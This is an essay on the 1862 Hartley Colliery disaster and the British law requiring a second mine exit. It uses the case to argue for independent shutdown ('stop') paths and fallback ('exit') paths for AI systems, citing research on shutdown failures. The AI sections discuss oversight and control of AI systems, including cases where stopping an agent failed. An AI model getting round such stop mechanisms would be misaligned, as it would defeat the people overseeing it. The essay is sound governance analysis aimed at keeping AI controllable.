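# The Hartley Colliery disaster, the 1862 two-shaft rule, and second shutdown and exit paths for AI systems

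## Mining through a single shaft before 1862, and the question it raises for AI

In the Hartley Colliery disaster of 16 January 1862, the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft of a coal mine at New Hartley, Northumberland, killing 204 men and boys. Within seven months, Parliament required coal mines to have a second way out. Some AI systems now have only one way for anyone to stop them, or only one way for the people who rely on them to manage without them. This raises the question of whether a similar rule could work for AI.

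### One shaft for everything

Before 1862 a British coal owner could lawfully work a deep mine with only one shaft. At Hartley, sinkers (specialists who dug shafts) began digging a single shaft, about 12 feet across, on 1 January 1845. In May 1846 they reached the lowest of three coal seams, 583 feet down. According to *Hartley Script*, a mining engineer's 2012 lecture, the shaft held two cages for men, materials and coal. It also held pumps, with wooden rods about a foot square, because the mine was very wet. Three bell ropes, one for each seam, were the miners' only means of signalling to the surface.

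Ventilation was a harder problem than space. Men, horses and lamps fouled the air, and the coal gave off firedamp, an explosive gas that is mostly methane. To clear these gases, a mine needs a steady current of air that enters at one opening and leaves at another. In a mine with two shafts, fresh air went down one (the downcast) and foul air came up the other (the upcast). Miners kept a furnace burning underground near the upcast. The heated air rose, and cold air came down the other shaft to replace it. Walls and doors in the passages forced the air through all the workings, since it would otherwise have taken the shortest route to the furnace.

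An owner with one shaft had to fit both airways inside it, so carpenters built a brattice, a partition that ran from the top of the shaft to the bottom. At Hartley, according to Boyd's 1879 history *Coal Mines Inspection*, one half of the shaft held the pumps and served as the upcast, and the other half held the cages and served as the downcast. The furnace burned in the middle seam, and a sloping passage led its hot gases into the upcast half. The Northern Mine Research Society's *New Hartley Colliery Shaft Accident* states that the brattice was made of three-inch planks.

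Only those planks separated the incoming air from the outgoing air. If they gave way, fresh air could cross from one half of the shaft to the other and go back up, and the men in the workings would get little or none of it.

### Warnings before Hartley

Critics had attacked the practice for decades. In 1816 Holmes, in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland*, blamed "parsimonious" owners who never sank a second shaft and relied on brattices instead. He wrote that brattices had failed and killed people in many places, most recently at Sheriff Hill Colliery. Holmes thought the remedy was simple and affordable, and he wanted some kind of official examination of mines.

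The fullest case came from South Shields, at the mouth of the Tyne. After an explosion at the town's St Hilda pit in June 1839, a public meeting set up the Shields Committee to investigate the causes of mining accidents. The committee reported in 1843, after three years' work, that mines in the north-east had too few shafts for the size of their workings, and so too little air. The railway engineer George Stephenson supported this view in evidence.

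The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, a review from February 1843, described one colliery that ventilated between 70 and 75 miles of passages through a single pit less than 14 feet wide. At another, the air was so bad that nobody could take a naked light more than a few yards from the bottom of the downcast, and the usual way of measuring the airflow might have blown up the mine. Very small lapses could cause a disaster. In 1826 an eight-year-old boy at Jarrow pit left a ventilation door open, gas built up, and the explosion killed 34 people. Yet the committee had seen constant care among the miners almost everywhere it went, and it declined to blame them: "The fault is in the system, not in the officers and men." It also thought that owners had come to rely far too heavily on safety lamps and neglected ventilation.

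The committee wanted Parliament to forbid new mines from depending on a single shaft split by a brattice. It argued that an explosion strong enough to break the brattice would also stop the ventilation, suffocating men who had survived the blast. This argument is more about air than escape, although two separate shafts serve both purposes.

Two scientists repeated the advice in 1845, the year sinkers started work at Hartley. According to Boyd, the geologist David Ansted told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that it was dangerous to have only one shaft and to rely on a partition of boards for a mine's safety. The chemist Lyon Playfair, whom the government had sent to Jarrow after another explosion killed 29 people there, condemned using a single pit at any large colliery.

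Parliament's acts of 1850, 1855 and 1860 brought in inspectors and safety rules but left the number of shafts to the mine owner. Many owners resented the idea of officials underground at all. During the 1842 debates on the first law to allow inspection, Lord Londonderry, who owned collieries, said he would tell an inspector to get down the pit as best he could and then stay there.

### What a second shaft would have cost

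*Hartley Script* reports that the owners of Hartley had considered a second shaft many times and rejected it as too costly. It also reports that ten of the eleven mines then working in the locality had a single shaft. The neighbouring colliery at Seaton Delaval had eight. Single shafts were less common elsewhere. William Coulson, the master sinker who dug the Hartley shaft, told the inquest that he had sunk 84 collieries, of which roughly twenty had one shaft.

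Hartley's single shaft, 12 feet across, cost about £3,600. A later estimate found that sinking two shafts 8.5 feet across instead would have cost £900 more, an increase of a quarter. The two narrower shafts would have had a combined area of about 113 square feet, the same as the single shaft. The owners would have had as much room for cages, pumps and air, with solid ground rather than planks between the two halves. The estimate does not account for the difficulty of arranging machinery in narrower shafts.

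The low price was also available only at the start. On the same figures, one 8.5-foot shaft cost roughly £2,250, so an owner who had already sunk a 12-foot shaft would have had to spend more than 60 per cent of the original outlay again to add a second.

Spending £900 on a second shaft would have saved the owners little money. The law assumed that a miner took the job knowing its dangers and that his wages reflected them, so the families of the dead had no claim on the colliery. After the disaster, the public gave £83,000 to a relief fund, about 92 times the price of the second shaft. An owner who weighed only his own costs could reasonably have decided against a second shaft, which helps to explain why 46 years of good advice after Holmes had so little effect on the mines around Hartley.

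### Single points of failure and independent paths

Engineers now call the weakness that Holmes and the Shields Committee described a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. The Hartley shaft was one, because anything that blocked it cut off the hoist, the pumps, the air supply and the signals together.

The usual remedy is redundancy, or having more than one way to do the same job, so that one can fail safely. Mines had some redundancy long before 1862. Hodgson, a clergyman, described two hoists at the main shaft of Felling Colliery, near Gateshead, in *An Account of the Accident*, his report on the 1812 explosion there. A steam engine normally drew up the coal, and a horse-driven winch could raise and lower the men when the engine had broken down or was under repair. Felling also had a separate upcast shaft with its own furnace.

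Duplicates help less when one event or shared weakness can disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Hartley's three bell ropes and the two airways on either side of the brattice were vulnerable in this way because they all shared one shaft. Even several shafts can share a weakness. At Heaton Colliery in Newcastle, in 1815, water from abandoned workings broke into the mine. The Northern Mine Research Society's *Heaton Colliery Inrush* notes that the shafts stood on the lower side of the seam, where water collects. Some men close to the breach ran for the shaft at once and got out, but few others escaped.

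A second path therefore needs to be independent of the first, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Independence has to be judged against particular events. Felling's horse winch was a good backup for a broken steam engine but useless against a blocked shaft, because both hoists used the same shaft. Hartley's partial second route had a similar limitation. At the mines inspector's request, the colliery had put a ladder in a small internal shaft between the lowest seam and the middle one, so that men could climb away from a flood. The ladder worked when the pumps stopped, but it led to a seam whose only way up was the main shaft.

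### Stopping an AI system and leaving it

For an AI system, "a second way out" could mean a second stop path or an exit path. A stop path is a complete chain of people, permissions and equipment by which someone can halt the system. An exit path is a way for people or organisations that depend on the system to go on safely without it. In a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients the doctors see first, the stop path might consist of a manager with the authority to switch the system off, an account that still works, and a network connection to the computers that run it. The exit path would be nurses who can still sort patients themselves, and records that they can open while the system is down.

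Having one of these does not provide the other. At Hartley, an engineman on the surface could stop the pumping engine, but that would only have endangered the men underground, because without the pumps the lowest seam would flood in little more than a day. Nobody could safely leave the engine off for long until the men had a way to the surface.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, describes the same difficulty with AI. It compares AI systems that work together to the doctors in a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day but all of them cannot take the same day off. Shutdown procedures that are safe for each system separately may therefore be unsafe in combination. A partial shutdown can be dangerous too. The agenda's example is a pilot who takes off as usual while the world's air traffic controllers are on strike. In both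 cases the stop command works as designed, at least for most of the systems, but people are harmed because nothing has taken over the work.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), covers both stopping an agent and protecting the people who then lose its service. In four of the five documented harms it considers, nothing stopped the system. That is a small sample, but it is reason enough to plan for stops that fail. The study proposes a non-digital way to intervene on the spot that does not rely on the agent, and a delay before certain irreversible actions, such as settling a bank transfer, so that a person has time to step in. Institutions would have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water supplies running. They would also keep offline copies of essential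 records and test that they can restore them. According to the study, neither existing law on continuity of services nor the current AI rules impose such a duty.

The mining rule belongs with the second group of proposals, those for exit paths, because it protected people inside the mine who needed to get out. Most proposals about AI concern shutdown, where someone outside the system wants to stop it before it harms others. A lawmaker could still apply the idea of an independent second path to shutdown, but the record of what second shafts did for miners would be weaker evidence that it would work.

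Writers on AI regulation have so far looked mostly to industries other than mining. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons with nuclear power and weapons, including the proposal to make AI developers, like nuclear operators, show that they keep risks below a set limit. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the Industrial Revolution, including the failure of the Red Flag Acts, which required a person to walk ahead of early road vehicles. No one appears to have published a comparison of the two-shaft rule with AI, so this report draws on separate research on mines, engineering reliability and AI.

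## The Hartley disaster of January 1862

The engine that blocked the shaft at Hartley Colliery was there to protect the mine from flooding. On 14 February 1852, according to *Hartley Script*, miners broke into old flooded workings and let in more water than the pumps could clear. The men and horses got out in time. The colliery's owners then bought the largest pumping engine in the north of England, which began to drain the mine in September 1855.

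The engine's beam, a cast-iron girder about 35 feet long and weighing over 40 tons, rocked on a central pivot like a see-saw. A steam piston moved one end, inside the engine house. The other end stuck out over the mouth of the shaft and carried the pump rods, or spears, which were long timbers joined end to end. The beam raised and lowered about 55 tons of rods and other gear about seven times a minute. Two of the pumps stood in the main shaft, and a third stood in a narrow shaft beside it that ran from the surface to the High Main, the highest of the three coal seams.

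The mine had no spare pump, and the lowest seam began to flood whenever the working pump stopped. *Hartley Script* therefore questions whether anyone could have maintained it properly. The owners had also placed the colliery's heaviest moving part directly above the miners' only exit.

### How the beam broke

At 10.30 a.m. on Thursday 16 January 1862, one shift was handing over to the next, so about twice the usual number of men and boys were underground. Sixteen or seventeen had already reached the surface, and eight more were on their way up in a cage.

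The spears broke before the beam did. William Coulson, the master sinker who had dug the shaft, later deduced this after finding that two spears had pulled apart under tension, the main one 12 to 14 feet below the surface and a lower one level with the High Main. Without the spears, the engine had no load, so the beam swung much faster and further than normal and hit equipment on the engine-house side. The shock snapped the brittle cast-iron beam in the middle. The outer half, which Grace's Guide's *Hartley Colliery* puts at more than 20 tons, fell down the shaft.

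A more usual type of pumping engine would have stalled. John Kenyon Blackwell, a mining engineer whom the Home Secretary sent to investigate, explained why in his report. In a Cornish engine, steam normally drove only one of the two strokes. It pulled the indoor end of the beam down, which raised the spears, and the weight of the spears then pulled the outdoor end back down. If the spears broke, nothing brought the beam back, so the engine stopped. At Hartley, steam drove the beam in both directions, so the engine could run without the weight of the spears. When they broke, nothing stopped it from racing until it destroyed itself.

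The wooden brattice seems to have deflected the falling beam away from the cage. Other debris snapped two of the cage's four chains, and four of the eight men fell while the other four held on.

The half-beam jammed between the High Main and the middle seam, known as the Yard Seam. It brought down a great deal of material from the shaft, including most of the brattice, pump rods, pipes and the wooden lining of the walls. The debris formed a plug about 30 yards deep, although the Northern Mine Research Society's *New Hartley* gives 7 fathoms, or 14 yards. Nearly everyone still underground was below the plug.

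### What the men lost

The broken beam stopped the pumps and caused the plug of debris that closed the only way out and blocked most of the airflow. Losing the brattice would have upset the ventilation even in an open shaft. Most of the men were at work in the lowest seam, the Low Main, which now began to flood.

The ventilation furnace in the Yard Seam kept burning with its outlet blocked, and it set fire to some of the surrounding rock and coal. A fire short of air gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. To escape the rising water, the men climbed from the Low Main to the Yard Seam, where the furnace was.

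The plug also kept rescuers from reaching the men. Hundreds of people offered to dig, but according to The Illustrated London News' *Dreadful Colliery Accident*, only two or three had room to work at a time. They hung from ropes in case the debris gave way beneath them. To find out whether anyone was alive, they stopped and listened for "jowling", the knocking that miners used as a signal.

### The rescue, 16 to 26 January

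Rescuers reached the men in the cage on the first night. They went down the narrow pump shaft, which had its own small winch, to the High Main, about 30 feet above the cage. From there they lowered a looped rope. George Sharp, the first man they lifted, caught on broken timbers, slipped out of the loop and fell to his death. William Shape and Ralph Robinson came up safely. Thomas Watson, a miner and lay preacher who had climbed down to pray with the men who had fallen, came up last.

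By nine o'clock on Friday morning the diggers were about 30 feet above the furnace drift, the sloping passage that joined the Yard Seam to the shaft. They thought they could hear the men below. Coulson, who had been travelling through Hartley by train on his way to another job, took charge late that afternoon.

The shaft then began to collapse. Only about the first 30 feet were lined with brick, and the beam had torn away much of the wood that lined the rest. By Saturday night so much stone had fallen from the sides that parts of the shaft were 27 feet across, more than twice the original width. The sinkers spent about twelve hours propping up the walls before they could safely go lower. From Sunday they dug a small hole down through the debris towards the furnace drift.

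On Monday 20 January a vapour began to come out of the pumps, and sinkers finishing their shifts felt sick. They suspected stythe, the local name for suffocating stale air. But stythe puts out lamps, and their lamp flames were growing, so they decided the gas must be carbon monoxide. At about three o'clock on Tuesday morning they broke through the debris, and so much gas poured out that others had to rescue the whole working party.

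The rescuers had to ventilate the shaft again before they could go on. They hung a cloth brattice and connected a boiler fire at the surface to the pump shaft, so that the heat would draw out the foul air. On Wednesday 22 January three volunteers got through the furnace drift into the Yard Seam and found the men and boys dead. The miners had put out the furnace and begun to clear a way through the drift. An axe and a saw they had used there were already rusty.

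Most of them had probably died several days earlier. James Armour, the overman (a senior foreman) who had led them up from the Low Main, wrote in his notebook at half past two on Friday afternoon, 28 hours after the beam fell, that several men "took extremely ill". *The Hartley Colliery Catastrophe*, an April 1862 newspaper article in Papers Past, reproduces the entry. It concludes that very few could have lived until Sunday, although rescuers believed they had heard signals as late as Saturday night.

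The rescuers therefore had a day or two to reach the men alive, but they needed six. Some of the best mining engineers in the country were at the pithead, and none could suggest anything better than clearing the shaft. More skill or more volunteers would hardly have cleared it four days sooner.

Recovery of the bodies had to wait until the ventilation was working and the shaft was secure. It began on the morning of Saturday 25 January and took about 17 hours. Most of the dead were buried on Sunday at Earsdon, a nearby village.

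### The number of dead

Early reports put the number of dead too high. The Illustrated London News reported 220 deaths, 215 from suffocation and five immediate, and Papers Past gave 219. The recovery parties brought up 199 bodies and then searched the Yard Seam again, and others went round the neighbouring villages to check that nobody was still missing.

*Hartley Script* reproduces a plan, apparently from the inquest, that lists five men killed in the shaft and 199 in the pit, a total of 204. The memorial at Earsdon gives the same total, according to Historic England's *Earsdon Hartley Disaster memorial, Wallsend, Tyne and Wear*. Four of the five men killed in the shaft fell from the cage when its chains broke, and the fifth, Sharp, died during the rescue, though accounts often describe all five as victims of the falling beam. No one below the blockage survived, and the youngest who died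 there were ten years old.

### The ladder and the Mill Pit

Hartley had one partial escape route and was working on another. The finished route was the inspector's ladder from the Low Main to the Yard Seam. It was meant for a sudden flood, which was "the only thing that was feared", according to the Newcastle Chronicle's report of the inquest. The ladder worked against water, since Armour got everyone up it and searchers at the end of the recovery found the lower part of its shaft flooded. But the men still depended on the main shaft to reach the surface.

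They were closer to a complete second route than this suggests. The High Main had another way to the surface, the pump shaft that the rescuers used on the first night. The Yard Seam was about 195 feet below the High Main, and *Hartley Script* states that only the main shaft connected the two. (The Northern Mine Research Society mentions a small shaft between them, but this seems unlikely, since the trapped men would surely have used it.) A ladder between the two seams would have let the men climb round the blockage. The route would not have been fully independent, because the pump shaft stood right beside the main shaft and a large enough collapse could have closed both.

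The unfinished route led to the Mill Pit, a neighbouring mine at Seaton Sluice on the coast. Miners were extending the Low Main workings to meet those of the Mill Pit and would have broken through within the year. Thomas Emerson Forster, who managed the eight-shaft colliery at Seaton Delaval and had long argued that mines should have several shafts, proposed the link. Unlike the ladder, it would have given men a way out if their own shaft closed for any reason.

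The falling beam could not have touched the Mill Pit's shaft, but the way to it ran through the Low Main, which stayed dry only while the Hartley engine was pumping. The men would have had about a day to leave before water closed that route too. That should have been long enough to walk out, though even the better of the two escape routes depended partly on the machine that failed.

Digging towards the Mill Pit was itself dangerous. Flooded old workings lay in that direction, and people feared a flood partly because the miners might break into them. Until the link was finished, the colliery accepted a higher risk of flooding to reduce the risk of another kind of accident, and it had the ladder for escape in the meantime.

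### The inquests and Blackwell's report

On 21 January, while the rescue was still going on, the coroner, Stephen Reed, opened an inquest on the five men from the shaft. He took little evidence because he expected to hold a fuller inquiry if the trapped men died. That second inquest ran from 4 to 6 February. *Hartley Script* puts the start of each inquest a day earlier.

Nobody carried out a post-mortem or analysed the gas. The colliery surgeon, Anthony Davison, judged that the men had died from breathing gas, and the jury agreed. Some accounts name the gas as carbonic acid, the old term for carbon dioxide, but the behaviour of the sinkers' lamps makes carbon monoxide much more likely.

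The engineers who gave evidence broadly agreed that the spears had failed before the beam, but they disagreed about why. Some thought that a pump piston had jammed and overloaded the spears. Others thought that the spears were in bad condition. John Hosking, the most prominent technical witness, had tested cast iron for the railway engineer Robert Stephenson after one of Stephenson's bridges collapsed. He believed that the lower spear had broken under its ordinary load. He said that its wood might have been of very good quality "at one time, but is not now".

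Hosking also criticised the beam, which was two huge castings bolted together with a six-sided hole through the middle for the pivot. Two of the hole's corners pointed straight up and down, which weakened the beam and gave cracks a place to start. A round hole would have been better practice. Wedges held the beam on its pivot, and Hosking thought from the hammer marks that they had been driven in too hard.

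Two other possible causes attracted more public attention. The broken surface showed holes inside the iron, up to six inches by four, that had formed as the casting cooled. Thirty-three days before the accident, hydraulic jacks had also failed while workmen were changing the bearings, dropping the beam three inches. The Morning Chronicle, a London newspaper, argued that the drop had started a crack at one of the holes, that a proper inspection would have found the crack, and that the managers were therefore to blame.

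Hosking rejected this. He thought holes were normal in such a large casting and did not seriously weaken it. He also thought a three-inch drop was too short to crack the beam, and that a badly damaged beam would not have lasted another 33 days. Finally, he pointed out that the whole broken surface was bright, whereas air would have rusted an older crack. This last argument is the strongest because it rests on visible evidence in the metal, while the others depended on his experience as an engineer.

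Blackwell's report, dated 15 February, agreed with Hosking and explained more fully why Hartley's machinery was more likely to fail than most. Besides the steam-driven return stroke, he blamed the choice of pumps. All three were bucket pumps, which lift water as the spear rises, so the spear has to carry the weight of the water as well as its own. Engineers therefore tended to make such spears light, and light spears break more easily. A plunger pump forces water up as the spear comes down, so a heavy spear is an advantage. Blackwell accepted that the lowest pump had to be a bucket pump, because men could still repair that kind if the mine flooded, but he thought the other two should have been plunger pumps.

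He also noted that no one had cleaned the sump for a long time. The sump was the pit at the bottom of the shaft from which the lowest pump drew its water, and dirt in it could obstruct the flow into the pump and strain the spear. Joseph Humble, who managed the underground work, said it had been at least four years since the last cleaning. John Short, the mechanic in charge of the engine, had wanted to clean the sumps, but he had been in the job only ten weeks. The inquest did not question his predecessor.

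According to Papers Past, simple and inexpensive measures could have kept the broken beam from falling into the pit if anyone had foreseen the danger. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and did not blame anyone for negligence.

### Two recommendations, one law

The jury also recommended that every working colliery have "at least a second shaft or outlet" so that men could escape if something blocked the first, and that engine beams in future be made of malleable metal. Malleable iron, such as wrought iron, tends to bend under a blow that would shatter cast iron.

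These recommendations addressed different stages of an accident. A tougher beam might have prevented this one, but it would not have helped men trapped when an explosion or a rockfall closed their shaft. A second outlet would have given the 199 below a way out, whatever had blocked the shaft, though it would not have saved the engine or the four men who fell from the cage.

Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that on 13 February the MP H. B. Sheridan asked the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, what he intended to do about both proposals. Grey replied that he was waiting for Blackwell's report and for answers to a circular he had sent to the mines inspectors.

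Forster had already told the inquest that he wanted Parliament to pass an act "this session" requiring two shafts. But he said the choice of metal "might be left to the people who put up the engines", and he did not expect anyone to install another cast-iron beam.

The owners' incentives support his distinction. An owner had his own reasons to pay for better metal, because he could lose his engine and even his mine if a beam broke. The Hartley shaft never reopened. A second shaft cost more and mainly protected his workers.

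Parliament took Forster's view. The act it passed in August regulated shafts but not engine beams. Wrought iron nevertheless became the usual material for beams in new pumping engines. At Clay Cross Colliery in Derbyshire, the engineers had planned a cast-iron beam for a new engine but switched to wrought iron after Hartley. According to a paper from 1863, the change added £480 to the cost of the engine, which came to £3,130. No law required owners to replace their existing cast-iron beams.

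## The two-shaft rule from 1862 to the present

Shortly after the Hartley accident, the Home Office asked its mines inspectors how many collieries in each district had only one shaft, and what the plan, depth and fittings of each shaft were. According to Boyd, the inspectors unanimously advised the government to enforce two exits at every colliery. Many people signed a petition from County Durham to the House of Commons for the same requirement, and Boyd took it to express the view of most colliery owners and viewers (the engineers who managed mines for them).

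The inquest jury's call for second shafts therefore had the support of officials and much of the industry before there was a bill. On 12 June 1862 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons that a bill would be ready in a few days. Hansard records him saying that it would not interfere much with the general working of mines, but would require a second shaft "in cases where that was practicable". He introduced the bill on 16 June, and it became law on 7 August.

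### The case against a law

Boyd records no opposition to the bill in Parliament, but some people argued that it was unnecessary because past statistics suggested an accident like Hartley was unlikely to happen again. The Spectator's *Colliery Legislation*, published on 1 March 1862, had already described a tendency to "cavil" at a law based on an accident "entirely without precedent".

The objection had some merit. Explosions, roof falls, floods and broken ropes killed miners in many pits, while nobody could point to an earlier disaster like Hartley. Three men died because of a defective rope while The Spectator was preparing its article, and the paper thought adequate inspection would have found the fault. The government might have saved more lives for less money by concentrating on ropes and lamps.

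One reply was that the argument for a second exit had never depended on the Hartley disaster. *Hartley Script* quotes a newspaper of the time that called the precaution common sense and said people should have learned it long before from the experience of miners, and even from the habits of burrowing animals.

The statistics were also a weak guide. Falling beams were rare, but other things could close a shaft too, and a short record can easily miss a rare accident that kills two hundred people. If each of ten single-shaft mines had a one-in-500 chance of losing its shaft in any year, the district would still have a better than one-in-three chance of going fifty years without such an accident, and its statistics would then include no sign of the danger.

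Supporters of mechanical ventilation said instead that the Hartley men would not have suffocated if a machine, rather than a furnace, had moved the air. A fan would probably have spared them the furnace's gas, but it could not have driven much air through the debris or given them a way out.

The Spectator wanted second shafts only for some pits, such as those whose workings stretched more than a mile from the shaft. It also proposed fining owners automatically after any accident, with the fine reduced or cancelled if the owner proved that the accident was unavoidable. Such a fine would have given owners a reason to replace frayed ropes as well as to sink shafts. It would have worked less well against rare disasters, since an owner who never expects to lose his shaft will worry little about the fine, and one who has just lost his mine may be unable to pay it. The two-shaft rule had the advantage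 of applying before an accident happened.

### Why the owners accepted it

Colliery owners had resisted earlier regulation. In 1854 they or their representatives went to London to influence the next year's mining act, and Boyd thought they succeeded so well that the act had little effect on colliery management. In 1862 they admitted that the new rule was just and paid for it "without much cavil". The BBC's *The Hartley Mining Disaster* mentions some opposition from owners who feared that the expense could put them out of business. The two accounts are compatible if those owners complained but did not organise against the bill.

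Public anger must have made open resistance difficult, but the terms were also easy to meet. New mines needed two shafts from the start, while existing mines had until 1 January 1865, almost two years and five months after the act passed. The sinkers at Hartley had taken 17 months to reach the lowest seam, so an owner who started promptly could dig a shaft of that depth with nearly a year to spare. New South Wales, then a British colony, passed its own two-opening rule in December 1862, in *An Act for the better regulation of Coal Fields and Collieries*, and gave existing collieries only until the end of 1863.

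British owners could also comply by connecting their workings underground to another shaft nearby. Where two collieries' workings almost met, this could cost far less than a new shaft. The link that miners were already digging from Hartley to the Mill Pit was one such connection.

Many owners probably had nothing to pay. If William Coulson's experience as a sinker was typical, about three-quarters of collieries already had more than one shaft. Their owners had paid for the extra shafts while some competitors had not, and a rule for everyone removed that disadvantage. This may help explain why so many Durham owners wanted the law.

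Property rights remained an obstacle for colliery owners who were willing to comply. Fowler and Lewis explain in *The Law of Collieries*, a legal handbook of 1884, that in mining districts one person often owned the surface and another the coal beneath it. Different people could even own different seams under the same field. Collieries commonly worked their coal under leases, and a lease might require the tenant to leave a barrier of coal untouched. A tenant who obeyed the new law by cutting through that barrier to reach a neighbour's shaft could have broken his lease.

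The government dealt with this on 24 July, at the bill's third reading in the House of Lords. According to Hansard, Earl de Grey and Ripon moved a clause that freed people from any existing agreement that would stop them from providing the second shaft or outlet, and from any penalty for breaking the agreement. The Lords agreed to the clause, but as worded it did not oblige a neighbour to share a shaft.

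In the same short debate, Lord Ravensworth pointed out that coal owners had not opposed the bill, and he hoped the government would show "every indulgence" to those whose position made it difficult to comply. De Grey admitted that only a strong case of necessity could justify such a measure. He had no doubt that the Home Secretary would treat the owners leniently because of how they had received the bill.

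The promise does not seem to have stopped collieries from arranging their second exits. Boyd reports that they were doing so in 1863, and that owners and inspectors were generally on good terms.

### What the 1887 act required

Parliament consolidated coal mining law in 1872 and again in 1887. The 1887 act applied to mines of coal, shale, fireclay and one type of ironstone. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, so the text of section 16 survives in the Irish Statute Book's *Prohibition of single shafts*. It shows how precise the rule had become 25 years after Hartley, though not all of its details necessarily date from the 1862 act.

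Section 16 prohibited an owner, agent or manager from employing anyone in a mine until the mine met several conditions, rather than ordering owners to dig. This was useful because an owner could not keep selling coal while he put off building a second outlet.

The first condition was that every working seam must connect with at least two shafts or outlets, giving the people employed there separate ways in and out. A second shaft that served only part of the mine was therefore not enough. Hartley might have qualified as safe under a rule that only counted shafts, because it had a small pump shaft, even though that shaft reached only the highest seam.

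The outlets could belong to different mines, so the planned route through the Mill Pit would have qualified, even though it depended on Hartley's own pumps. Section 16 did not require a second route to stay open if the machinery in the first shaft failed.

The next change required the two outlets to be at least fifteen yards apart at every point, which reduced the chance that one collapse, fire or explosion would close both. Exceptions in later acts suggest that the previous minimum was ten feet, and the damage at Hartley shows why that was too little. After the beam fell, the sides of the 12-foot shaft crumbled until parts of it were 27 feet across. If the damage was even, the shaft widened by seven and a half feet on each side, which would have left only two and a half feet of ground between it and a second shaft ten feet away.

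The mine also needed a passage between the two outlets, at least four feet wide and three feet high. Passages made after the act came into force at the start of 1888 had to be four feet high. Without a passage, men at the bottom of a blocked shaft might have had no way to reach the open one. The minimum size stopped owners from meeting the rule with a hole too small for a crowd of miners to get through, though miners still had to walk bent double in a four-foot passage.

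Finally, each outlet had to have proper apparatus for raising and lowering people. The owner had to keep it at the mine, and if it was not in regular use it had to be "constantly available". Few men could climb out of a shaft hundreds of feet deep without a hoist, so this condition prevented an owner from keeping a second shaft that nobody could use. However, it did not require the hoists to have separate power supplies, so two hoists that took their steam from the same boilers could still have failed together.

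Besides prosecution, the law allowed the Attorney General to ask one of the superior courts for an injunction, an order to stop work in the mine, whether or not anyone had brought other proceedings. A rich owner might treat a fine as a running cost, but an injunction cut off the mine's income. The government had to give at least ten days' written notice before applying. That delay was tolerable for a missing shaft, which might take a year or more to dig, but it made the injunction useless in an emergency.

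### Who did not have to comply

Some exceptions were unavoidable because men had to go down one new shaft before they could connect it underground to another. Section 18, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Exceptions from provisions as to shafts*, allowed people to work from a single shaft while joining it to another or searching for minerals in a new mine, provided that no more than twenty were below ground at a time.

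The same limit applied to another exemption, which the Home Secretary could grant if a mine's known minerals would not repay the cost of a second outlet. He could also exempt a mine near the end of its life. Once the workings reached the boundary, miners often went back to remove the pillars of coal they had left to hold up the roof, which could cut off one of the exits.

The limit of twenty reduced the number of people one accident could trap, from about two hundred at Hartley to twenty, but it did not make an accident less likely or reduce the danger to each of the twenty. The exemption for poor mines did not depend on how dangerous the mine was, so the Home Secretary could in principle excuse one with a weak shaft and bad air because its coal was worth too little.

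The Home Secretary could also exempt a mine while a shaft was being sunk, or after an accident had put one of its outlets out of use. He could attach conditions, but here the act set no limit on the number of people underground. He could also allow a smaller connecting passage, for instance where the seams were very thin.

Older shafts were permanently exempt from the distance rule. Owners could keep shafts sunk before 1865 even if they were less than ten feet apart. Shafts begun later, but before the 1887 act took effect, could stay if they were more than ten feet apart. Shafts could not be moved and would have been expensive to replace, so Parliament accepted that some pairs of exits would remain too close together for as long as the mines stayed open.

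### From shafts to escape routes

A miner could work far from either shaft, where a roof fall could trap him even if both were open. Parliament took up this problem in 1911, in a bill that its sponsor in the Lords said affected over a million workers. The November version of the relevant clause, given in Hansard (1911), kept the two outlets and the fifteen yards between them, and raised the minimum height of all the connecting passages to four feet unless the mine had an exemption.

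It also required every part of the mine where ten or more people worked at once to have two ways to the surface, arranged so that if either became impassable "at any point", people could leave by the other. This requirement came closer to defining independence than any measurement did. Two passages that met in one tunnel before reaching the shafts would break this rule, because one rockfall in the tunnel would close both.

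The 1911 clause also strengthened the protection against contracts. The 1862 version covered only agreements made before the act, while the 1911 clause covered any agreement and protected people from damages and injunctions. MPs apparently removed a proposed exemption for preparatory work in new mines, but the exemption for mines that could not repay the cost of a second shaft remained. Ireland, by then independent, still had the main requirements of two outlets, the fifteen yards and the ten-person rule in its own act of 1965, according to the Irish Statute Book.

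In Britain, the *Mines and Quarries Act 1954* kept the old distance, now written as 45 feet, and also required the exits to give workers "alternative, and ready" ways in and out. If a shaft needed a hoist and a worker could not use the hoist, the shaft did not legally count as available to him. A broken hoist could therefore leave a mine with only one legal exit, even if the shaft itself was sound.

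The act also set out what to do when an exit failed during a shift. A manager who believed that people would not face undue risk could let those already underground finish their shift. Others could work underground only during the 24 hours after the breakdown, and only to keep the mine safe, look after animals or restore the lost exit. The manager had to post a notice explaining his decision and alert the district inspector and the workers' representative, if they had one. The inspector could overrule him and have people withdrawn. If the decision led to an accident and someone sued, the court would presume the manager negligent unless he proved otherwise.

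The act compromised by letting work continue on one exit for a short time while giving the manager a personal reason to be careful. Sending everyone out as soon as a hoist broke would often have been unnecessary, and someone had to repair it. But a mine that could run indefinitely on one exit would soon have lost most of the benefit of having two.

Other sections dealt with less obvious ways both exits could fail. *Provision of shafts and outlets in coal, &c., mines*, on legislation.gov.uk, gives these sections as later amended. No more than nine people could normally work in a place without two entirely separate routes to different outlets. The routes had to be safe to walk along, with signs at the junctions showing where each led. If several dead ends depended on the same junction, the nine-person limit applied to all the workers in them combined, so a manager could not avoid it by spreading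 them out. Each shaft's hoist also had to serve that shaft alone, unless an inspector agreed otherwise. If two shafts had shared a hoist, one breakdown could have stopped hoisting in both.

The 1954 act also changed the rules on exemptions. The minister or an inspector could excuse a mine from having two outlets only if satisfied that nobody would face undue risk from the exemption. The value of the coal was no longer a reason in itself. Regulations for a particular mine could still allow up to thirty people to work with one outlet, more than the 1887 limit, but could impose conditions.

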